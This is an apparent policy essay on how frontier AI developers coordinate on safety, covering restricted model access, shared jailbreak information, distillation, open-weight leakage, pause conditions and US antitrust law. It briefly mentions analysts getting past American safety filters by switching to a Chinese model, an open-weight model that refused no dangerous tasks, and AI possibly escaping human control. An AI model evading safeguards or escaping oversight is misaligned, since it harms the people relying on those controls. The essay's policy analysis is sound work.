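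Members may also gain a commercial lead. Several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Two launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and competitors without Mythos had to match them with weaker tools. Anthropic also gained some very large potential customers. The ProMarket analysis that aicentral cites also noted that AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting their models. Whether exclusive membership is lawful is a separate question. The danger seems real enough, given what the model found, but it justifies an exclusive group only while members use the time to make repairs that reach other people.

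OpenAI later took a similar approach. When it announced the wide release of its Astra model in September, it initially limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A customer who wants the strongest tools therefore faces similar restrictions at both companies.

### Sharing information about copied models

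OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta have since joined. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways to get round a model's safeguards)
- attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or tamper with them
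- abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for instance in designing weapons or attacking computer systems

Only members of the Frontier Model Forum receive the information they share. By February 2026 they had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and the Forum was planning a trial with other frontier developers (the Forum's *Progress Update*). All six members are American, and SpaceXAI was not among them in June.

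In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to catch Chinese competitors copying their models. The copying is done by distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Distillation is called "adversarial" when it is done on an industrial scale against the provider's terms of service. A copier who spreads the questions over several providers may look like an ordinary customer to each of them, so pooling information should make the pattern easier to see.

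Stopping the copying protects the members' investment, which benefits only the members. Meserole argues that it also protects the public, because distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier then releases the copy for anyone to download, criminals can use it without filters. The danger is plausible, though the companies would have good commercial reasons to stop copying even if it were harmless. People who would have used the cheaper copy are worse off, including defenders, who sometimes need a model without filters, as Hugging Face did in July.

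Legal worries limit how much members share. ICLE, an American law and economics research centre, cites the Bloomberg report as showing that the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed them to tell each other about distillation. If that uncertainty holds back warnings about dangerous copies, it also harms people outside the Forum.

### The American restrictions of June 2026

In June the US government restricted models from two developers. This affected customers much as a shared measure might have, but the developers had not agreed on anything.

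On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about a jailbreak in Fable 5. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that Amodei had refused a request to withdraw the models voluntarily, arguing that one narrow jailbreak didn't justify it. Anthropic couldn't tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The public mostly lost Fable 5, because Mythos 5 had only been available to a small group of vetted partners (Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*). About 200 companies in Project Glasswing kept access to Anthropic's cyber capabilities, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

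On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US companies, as well as federal agencies and national laboratories, and four days later it lifted the order completely. By then Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, had sued the government over the harm to its developers in Canada. That loss was easy to identify, but it is much harder to name who benefited, because the order prevented harm only if somebody would have exploited the jailbreak during those 18 days.

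The episode led Anthropic to block the jailbreak and begin working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on common standards for judging how serious a jailbreak is. If such standards lead developers to fix the worst problems sooner, they could also help people who use none of these companies' products.

OpenAI hadn't planned to restrict GPT-5.6, its new family of models, but at the end of June it agreed to a request to supply them only to US companies and organisations that the White House had vetted. Roughly 20 customers had access at first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI had concluded that the model did not cross its risk threshold, but acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks. In a leaked memo, Altman called the limited release a departure from the company's preferred method. Formally, OpenAI made the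 decision, but it had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused a similar request.

These restrictions based access to a model on nationality, but software has the same flaws in every country. A foreign hospital may run the same software as an American one and need the same tools to defend it. Withholding the tools from the hospital makes sense only if doing so also keeps them from attackers and the hospital gets its patches some other way.

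### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read it. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately with unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had found such weaknesses and said there was no immediate, widespread threat. Eight technology companies backed the government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

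Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both planned to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedules.

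In their joint statement, the companies make no promises to each other, and they disagree with at least part of the government. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that the administration had asked developers to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The companies wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which the news agency AFP took as apparent confirmation that their tests were continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). VandeHei also reports that the administration has quietly rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. When a model arrives late, outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether its developer, a group of developers or the government caused the delay.

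Better cryptography is close to a public good, because it reaches most people through ordinary software updates. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that individuals would be protected automatically if they kept their applications up to date and used reputable services. He added that about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). Updates can't protect data that spies have already copied and are keeping until they can read it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are collecting data for this purpose, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

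Very few people, however, know what the weaknesses are. The NSA's detailed guidance is mainly for classified and military networks and their contractors (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*). The government also promised information and help to companies in sectors such as finance, energy and healthcare (The Paypers, in *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*). Independent experts mostly had to guess. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian understood that those who knew the details had sworn to keep them secret (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

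European governments complained that they lacked full information and had to reassure their citizens without it, according to a Politico report relayed in Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*. They had been in the same position in the spring, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Secrecy probably protects Europeans from attackers for now, but a government that doesn't know which systems are weak can't decide which to replace first, so it can do less with the time secrecy gives it.

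### Commitments tied to a place

The commitments with the widest membership are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories came from the United States, Europe, the Middle East, South Korea and China, and their promises had no geographical limit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state what level of risk it considered intolerable. It also promised not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

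On paper, the commitments protected everyone in the world, but each company set its own limits, nobody was responsible for checking them, and there was no penalty for missing the deadline. About a dozen of the 20 companies had published a framework by the spring of 2025. The commitments are now mainly of historical interest, because governments have begun to put similar duties into law. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, though a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on model development for three years, as Lau and colleagues report.

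The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, has a definite territory. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of general AI models. It has three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all such providers. The chapter on safety and security is only for providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" if their training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signatories of that chapter undertake to assess and reduce four main risks:

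- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They also agree to secure their models against theft and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI signed all three chapters in the summer of 2025. Musk's xAI signed only the one on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any. The Act applies to anyone who puts a model on the EU market, wherever they are based and whether or not they signed, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

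The Act defines systemic risk by a model's impact on the EU market, including harm to public health, safety and society. It is therefore meant to protect even Europeans who never use AI, but not people in Brazil. In practice, Brazilians may get much of the same protection, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole world. If it trains the model to refuse requests for weapons, the model will refuse them in Brazil too. Securing a model against theft also protects people outside Europe, since a stolen model can do harm anywhere.

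Other safeguards can apply in Europe alone. A developer can send risk reports to the AI Office and not to other governments, or monitor European accounts more closely. Outsiders could test for some differences by sending the same dangerous requests from several countries, but they can't see a company's monitoring or security. A company's European promises therefore may not describe what it does elsewhere. They are more likely to describe its practice everywhere if it has difficulty separating customers by place. Anthropic had this difficulty in June, when an order about foreigners led it to withdraw its models from Americans too.

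A developer may also respond to local rules by keeping a product out of that market. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models barred people and companies based in the EU from using them. Anyone else could download the models, so Europeans could still be harmed by someone misusing them elsewhere.

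## Developers and countries that stay outside

Hugging Face's staff finished their analysis with a Chinese model after American safety filters blocked them in July. They were defending their company, but a criminal can switch models too. A shared measure loses some of its benefit if outsiders supply what its participants withhold. Economists call this loss leakage, a term they use mostly about climate policy. When one country taxes carbon and some of its factories move to a country that doesn't, their emissions there offset part of the first country's reduction.

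Leakage from an AI safety measure can happen in three ways:

- Users switch to an outsider's model.
- Outsiders catch up while the participants wait.
- A capability that the participants withhold appears in a model that anyone can download.

### How the benefit leaks away

Many users can easily switch models. OpenRouter is a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the files needed to run them, went from a negligible share of OpenRouter's traffic to a majority, according to Technically's *What's going on with open weight models*. Price seems to explain much of the shift. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* describes many users leaving expensive frontier models for cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. OpenRouter's customers can change models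 with almost no effort, so they are probably more willing to switch than ordinary ChatGPT subscribers.

The effect of a safety measure depends more on which users switch to an outside developer than on how many do. Most subscribers never ask for help with a weapon, so they have no reason to leave a developer that refuses to give it. The few who want such help have the strongest reason to switch. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on offensive hacking and on biology that could serve medicine or weapons. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If those few users switch to a model like this, developers who agreed to refuse such requests could lose most of the safety benefit even while keeping 99% of their users.

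The risk that outsiders catch up arises mainly when participants agree to a delay. An outsider that sees a chance to take the lead may hurry and test less. But a delay can also slow down outsiders that distil the participants' models, because they have less to learn from if the participants hold back their newest ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is already struggling because American developers hide more of their models' reasoning. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and nobody outside them knows how much it contributes.

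Leakage is hardest to reverse when a model can be downloaded. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in June because the model ran on computers the company controlled. Alibaba couldn't do the same with its Qwen models, which people had downloaded more than a billion times by March. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that it was already too late to confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had just urged organisations to prepare for faster attacks, and Uren thought they had reached the same conclusion.

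Project Glasswing's repairs can also help attackers, because a fix can show where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive them in an update. In October, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, used Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Attackers may therefore be able to use a free model to exploit a flaw that a restricted model found, before the repair reaches users.

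### How far behind the outsiders are

The gap between the participants' models and the outsiders' limits how long a measure can work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

In cybersecurity the gap appears to be wider. On 16 October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the closed models. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute compared slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

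| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | General | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The best of the year so far | General | 4 months |

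These figures depend a good deal on the test. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so public tests may make the gap look smaller than it is.

A gap measured in days can also correspond to a large difference in ability when the leaders are improving quickly. In November, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Leading developers may also have stronger unreleased models, which would make their real lead longer than any of these figures.

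Tom's Hardware reported in November that the gap could grow to nine months, because the US government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips elsewhere in Asia and American developers had improved their defences against distillation. Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases because it lacked chips.

An outsider could also be a company that isn't Chinese and doesn't publish its models. Like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, Meta's models score above the Chinese ones. If the other three agreed on a delay without Meta, it might need only weeks to match whatever they held back.

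### Total effort, best effort and weakest effort

Some safety measures survive the absence of a capable developer and others don't. The economist Jack Hirshleifer explained the difference for public goods in general in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983). Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each family builds a sea wall along its own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall, so the least careful family decides how well everyone is protected. If several batteries instead fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the whole city, and only the best shot matters. In the more familiar case, everyone's contributions simply add up. With x₁ to xₙ standing for the efforts of n people, the amount of protection is

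- total effort: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- best effort: the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ
- weakest effort: the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ.

Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied the distinction to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). One country could deflect an asteroid for all the others. Cuts in greenhouse gases add up across countries. Eradicating smallpox required success everywhere, because the virus could have spread again from the last country that had it.

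AI safety measures can be placed in the same scheme, though some fit it only roughly.

| Measure | Effort that counts most | What one capable outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a way to control agents | Best | Little harm, and it can use the method too |
| Securing internal tests | Total | Add its own risk to everyone else's |
| Refusing to help build weapons | Weakest | Help the people whom the others refuse |
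| Delaying a dangerous capability | Weakest | End the delay by releasing first |

Two developers are enough to produce a useful method of control, but if nineteen out of twenty refuse to help with weapons, they may achieve little because the last one can still help. Refusal is somewhat more effective in practice, because only an outsider with a good enough model can undermine it. If outsiders are several months behind, the refusal protects people for that long.

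Hirshleifer also found that people tend to neglect best-effort goods, since each hopes someone else will provide them, but that the problem is milder when the weakest effort determines the result. For example, a family that neglects its flood wall floods its own house. By the same logic, a developer or government that fears an AI disaster has its own reason to match the participants' precautions. It has much less reason if it doubts the danger or thinks getting ahead is worth the risk.

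### Two calculations with an outsider

Suppose that five developers each carry a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given period, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.90%.

Four of them agree on precautions that halve their risk, and the fifth stays out. If the outsider carries on as before, the probability falls to

1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.99 = 2.97%.

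But the outsider may gain users from the other four and hurry to make use of its opportunity. If its risk doubles to 2%, the probability is

1 − 0.995⁴ × 0.98 = 3.95%.

Leakage removes about half of the improvement, but everyone is still safer than without the agreement. The outsider's risk would have to almost triple to cancel the benefit. Total risk is the sum of the five developers' risks, so the four developers' precautions reduce it by the same amount whatever the fifth does.

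Whether doubling the outsider's risk outweighs the agreement's benefit depends on how risky the outsider was at the start. If it was already the most dangerous developer, with a 5% risk of causing a disaster, the overall probability of a disaster before the agreement is 8.74%. If its risk then doubles to 10%, the overall probability rises to 11.79%, even though the other four developers have reduced their own risks.

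The three-month delay in the earlier example is more fragile, because its benefit depended on no outsider releasing a comparable model in the meantime. Suppose an outsider releases one after a month, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, to a third.

| | No outsider | Outsider releases after one month |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to subscribers | $300 million | $100 million |
| Benefit to all residents, subscribers included | $1 billion | $333 million |
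| Benefit to the world | $4 billion | $1.33 billion |
| Cost to subscribers | $600 million | $600 million |

For the world, the benefit is still more than twice the cost, but the country's residents as a whole now lose from the delay instead of gaining. A government that counted only its own residents would want to be confident that no outsider would release an equivalent model for at least 1.8 months, but two weeks would be enough if it counted everyone.

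Subscribers lose the full $600 million only if they all stay with the participants. If they all moved to the outsider as soon as its model came out, they would lose only the first month's $200 million, which is still twice what they gain. But the participants would lose their customers, and the outsider's risk would probably grow.

It is also a guess that the benefit shrinks in proportion. If the repair takes the full three months and the outsider's model has the same flaw, the first month may bring almost no benefit. If the participants publish the repair and the outsider adopts it, much more of the benefit could remain.

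On these figures, a developer 93 days behind wouldn't spoil a three-month delay, since its equivalent model would arrive about when the delay ended. But the participants would have used up nearly all of their lead, so a second delay soon afterwards would be much harder to justify.

### Anthropic's conditions for a pause

Anthropic set out what it would take to stop altogether in an essay published some months before Amodei's. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the company's Anthropic Institute, is about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that design and build their own successors. Favaro and Clark think that this isn't inevitable but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. They would like the world to have the option of a temporary pause, so that society and alignment research can keep up. A meaningful pause would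 have to meet these conditions:

- Several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier take part.
- The laboratories are in more than one country.
- They agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have really stopped.
- The terms specify what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the means of verification existed and the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front. A slowdown that only lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe, as the outsider with a 5% risk does in the example. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a research and advocacy group, appealed to all laboratories to stop large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal,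 but no laboratory paused. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow.

Verification is probably the hardest condition to meet. Favaro and Clark note that a training run uses general-purpose equipment and is much easier to hide than a missile silo. They add that a developer who quietly carried on could take the lead. A participant who cheats secretly does the same damage as an outsider, but the other participants don't know they should respond. Favaro and Clark's example of successful verification is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987. But such inspection systems took decades to build, and they don't think the world has that long.

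Felstead describes a more detailed proposal, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, for starting and ending a pause. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The scheme specifies when to stop, but evaluators might never test an outsider's model.

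A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes from Anthropic's conditions that a pause would need both the United States and China. Amodei's September plan starts with developers in democratic countries. The two positions are compatible. A full stop of unknown length gives outsiders time to overtake the developers that stop, but a group with a lead can slow down for as long as the lead lasts. Amodei also urged the US government to tighten controls on chip exports to China and act against distillation. Both measures would lengthen that lead. But he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries didn't slow down, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*.

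### The Chinese response

China's state media rejected the plan within two days. A China Daily editorial on 14 September likened it to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list, and added: "A global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global." China Daily thought the Americans wanted to hold back Chinese AI, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call* also quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI.

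The editorial's objection about the plan's reach is well founded. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion article from a country that belongs to neither camp, makes the same point. Chinese open-weight models already run applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, and rules for Western developers alone can't reach them. Anthropic's own conditions for a pause also support the objection.

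The accusation about motives is harder to judge. The plan would help American companies keep their lead, as Amodei openly wants, but that doesn't mean the danger is invented. In an updated safety framework published on the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body observed that AI was tending towards recursive self-improvement and might escape human control. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, predicted that no company would slow down, since each only wants the others to. This is too sweeping, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed training by some weeks, but those delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei would like to gain.

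China also sees a benefit in the openness that causes leakage. *China's open-weight AI a boon for the world* (China Daily, 2026) argues that open-weight models make AI accessible to everyone instead of leaving it with corporate giants. People outside the United States have some reason to agree, since an order like the American one in June can't reach a model already on their computers. To join an agreement on withholding dangerous capabilities, Chinese developers would have to stop publishing some of their best models. That would be a bigger change for them than for Anthropic or OpenAI, which mostly sell access to their models.

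Chinese officials have often said they want international rules. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute concerned about AI catastrophe, quotes the Foreign Ministry's support in 2023 for discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. In July 2026 China launched its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Its 29 founding members include Brazil and Russia but not the United States, the European Union, Britain or Japan, according to KBC's *China positions itself as a leader in global AI governance*.

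### What a narrow agreement can still do

An agreement without China could still give the participants more time. In the delay example, a month's head start was worth $1.33 billion to the world, far less than $4 billion but more than the cost. The time is most valuable if the participants use it to work on something outsiders will also use, such as a published method for controlling agents or a repair to common software. Their lead still limits how long they can wait, and it shrinks if a new developer reaches the frontier without joining.

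A narrow agreement might also attract members. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in 1987, and every country eventually joined. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) attributes much of this to the treaty's restrictions on trade with countries outside it, which meant that countries lost customers by staying out. From 1990, a fund also helped poorer members with their costs.

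American controls on chips could give China a similar reason to join, but only if joining would ease them. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it does, they encourage it to build its own chips, as Huawei and DeepSeek are trying to do. Enforcement would also be harder than with the ozone treaty, since customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators but not a downloaded model.

Washington and Beijing have started smaller, with a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, which they agreed on after their presidents' September summit. They also plan to hold a dialogue in November. A warning about an escaped agent can help both countries even if neither slows down, so they can cooperate on incidents without first agreeing on pace.

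## Whether United States antitrust law counts safety as a benefit

American developers could agree on a delay without waiting for China, but their own customers could then sue them. Four subscribers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. The outcome of such suits depends largely on whether safety can excuse an agreement that restrains competition, and whether a court may count benefits to people who aren't buyers in the relevant market.

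### The two tests under section 1

Section 1 of the Sherman Act makes every agreement "in restraint of trade" illegal. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little. For example, a bakery that promises its bread to one shop can't sell that bread to another. The Supreme Court has therefore long read the section as prohibiting only unreasonable restraints. A plaintiff must first prove that an agreement existed, and the court then usually applies one of two tests.

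Some agreements are per se illegal, meaning courts condemn them without examining their effects or justification. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output usually fall into this class. Felstead quotes a 1984 case about televised college football, in which the Supreme Court justified the rule on the grounds that the probability that such agreements harm competition "is so high". If a court put a safety agreement in this class, it would ignore the AI developers' evidence about the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. The Justice Department can also prosecute per se illegal agreements as crimes, and an executive can go to prison for up to ten years.

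Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason, which has these steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in the relevant market, for instance through higher prices or worse products.
2. The defendants show that it also has a procompetitive benefit, such as a new product that none of them could have made alone.
3. The plaintiff shows that they could have achieved this benefit with less harm to competition.
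4. If the plaintiff can't show that, some courts weigh the harm against the benefit. They include the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind judges in California.

The test a court applies often decides the case. The legal scholar Michael Carrier found that 97% of the rule-of-reason cases decided in the decade to 2009 ended at the first step, because the plaintiff couldn't show harm to competition. If a case gets further, the developers have to present safety as a benefit to competition. That is fairly easy if the agreement gives customers a better product, but much harder if it mainly protects people who aren't customers from being hacked.

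### Where the shared measures fall

Courts would probably judge most shared safety measures under the rule of reason. Felstead thinks courts would uphold many of these measures, including joint testing and the exchange of incident reports.

| Measure | Likely test | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason | Adding prices, customers or release plans |
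| Joint testing | Rule of reason | Learning when a rival's unreleased model is due |
| Common thresholds | Rule of reason, if the standard is open and voluntary | A duty to withhold models that fail |
| Restricted access | Neither, if each developer decides alone | An agreement to refuse the same customers |
| Coordinated delay | Possibly per se illegal | A binding promise not to release |

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research some protection. Courts must apply the rule of reason to competitors who carry out a research venture by contract. If the competitors also notify the government, a successful plaintiff can collect only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. Felstead expects the Act to cover developers who design safety tests together or exchange ways of measuring a model's robustness. The Act probably doesn't cover a coordinated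 delay, because it excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product.

The Act also guarantees the rule of reason to organisations that write technical standards, but not to the companies that take part in them. This caution is justified because companies can use safety standards to exclude competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, and a proposal to allow plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390. The steel conduit makers said that plastic was a fire hazard. The Supreme Court held in Allied Tube (1988) that antitrust law applied to what they had done. A capability threshold that the leading AI developers write for themselves could similarly exclude a new competitor.

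Coordinated delay is the hardest safety measure to classify under antitrust law. According to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026), the law firm Vinson & Elkins considers a pact to slow innovation close to the core of what antitrust law prohibits, and the rule of reason a fragile basis for defending it. Developers could answer that they would sell as many subscriptions as before, and that courts sometimes refuse to condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without studying it, an exception Felstead also notes.

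The exception may offer little protection. In Maricopa County (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that judges had little antitrust experience with health care, but the Supreme Court applied the per se rule anyway. The Justice Department has also treated agreements to slow innovation as antitrust violations. In 1969 it sued American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Unlike that delay, a delay in AI development is meant to protect the public, but a court that applied the per se rule wouldn't consider the difference.

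### Why an effective pause is legally riskier

Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, when one developer's model fails a safety test, other developers stop work on similar models. Felstead assessed the antitrust risk of each of the scheme's four versions.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low |
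| Pausing agreement | A contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and pause | High, perhaps per se illegal |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells them when to pause | Between these two |
| Pausing requirements | Obeying a law or regulation | None |

Under voluntary pausing, a developer that stops its own work after learning of a rival's failed test hasn't agreed to anything. Competitors may legally watch and copy each other. In Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a case against regional telephone companies that had stayed out of each other's territories, because nothing in the complaint suggested they had agreed to do so.

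The mutual auditor is meant to achieve the effect of an agreement without a contract between competitors. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor using objective tests would give developers an arguable case for the rule of reason. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had agreed with each other, though each had dealt with the retailer Toys "R" Us. They had promised the retailer that they would keep certain toys from discount clubs if their competitors did too. Developers who sign with an auditor only because their rivals are signing would be in a similar position.

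In June 2026 Felstead pointed out that the features that would make a pause work (commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating) would also help a plaintiff prove the agreement and its terms. The same is true of ordinary cartels. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that a cartel's main problem is detecting members who secretly cut prices, so a well-run cartel also needs inspections and penalties. Developers could reduce their legal risk by leaving these features out, but then each would have less reason to trust the others to stop. Anthropic's conditions for a pause include common triggers and verification, so a pause that met them would be among the riskiest to defend.

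### Whether safety can justify a restraint

The most important precedent is National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a customer who hadn't yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. Many of those at risk would have been third parties, since people who drive over a bridge usually haven't hired its engineer.

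The Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. It reasoned that Congress had decided competition was good for customers, so defendants can't escape liability by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The Court didn't consider whether low fees made bridges less safe. According to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978)*, the Court also held that neither free speech nor freedom of association protected such agreements. That may matter to executives who responded to each other in essays and posts.

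FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association (1990) is closer still in one respect, because the people said to benefit paid nothing. Lawyers in Washington, DC, who represented poor defendants at the city's expense refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low, that higher fees had improved poor defendants' representation and that only a boycott would have brought the increase. It still held the boycott per se illegal. It compared the per se rule to a speed limit, which applies even to drivers who would have hurt nobody.

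Both groups had a financial interest in their agreements. AI developers might too, since they could save billions by racing less. In NCAA v. Alston (2021), the Court made clear that better motives wouldn't have helped. The NCAA, which runs college sports, asked for lenient treatment because of its educational mission. All nine justices refused, and the Court said that those who want special treatment for social objectives should ask Congress.

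These cases can also be read as counting safety as a benefit. In Professional Engineers, the Court listed safety, along with quality and durability, among the things that competition improves. If safety is part of what customers buy, an agreement that gives them a safer product can be procompetitive. California Dental Association v. FTC (1999) offers some support, because the Court thought that dentists' limits on advertising might help patients, who find it hard to check a dentist's claims. Customers can't inspect an AI model either, so developers could argue that a common test gives customers information that competition alone doesn't.

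The Ninth Circuit went further in Epic Games v. Apple (2023), which challenged Apple's rule that iPhone users must get their apps from Apple's own store. The court accepted better security and privacy as procompetitive reasons for the rule, because many customers want them and they set the iPhone apart from its rivals. This reasoning helps a developer that sells a safer model, but it helps much less with a coordinated delay, because developers that all wait for the same period no longer offer customers a choice between caution and speed.

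The counter-reading is therefore strongest for joint testing and shared research, where developers cooperate to make something better. It is weaker where they argue that less competition would make the market safer. A delay while they repair a known flaw falls between these two cases.

A court that accepted safety as a form of quality might still reject the delay in the earlier example, because subscribers gain $300 million from it and lose $600 million. They would break even only if the repair lowered the chance of disaster by two percentage points instead of one. Plaintiffs could also argue at the third step that developers should publish the repair and let each company decide when to release its model. The developers' best answer would be that every company's models endanger subscribers, so one company's caution doesn't protect even its own customers.

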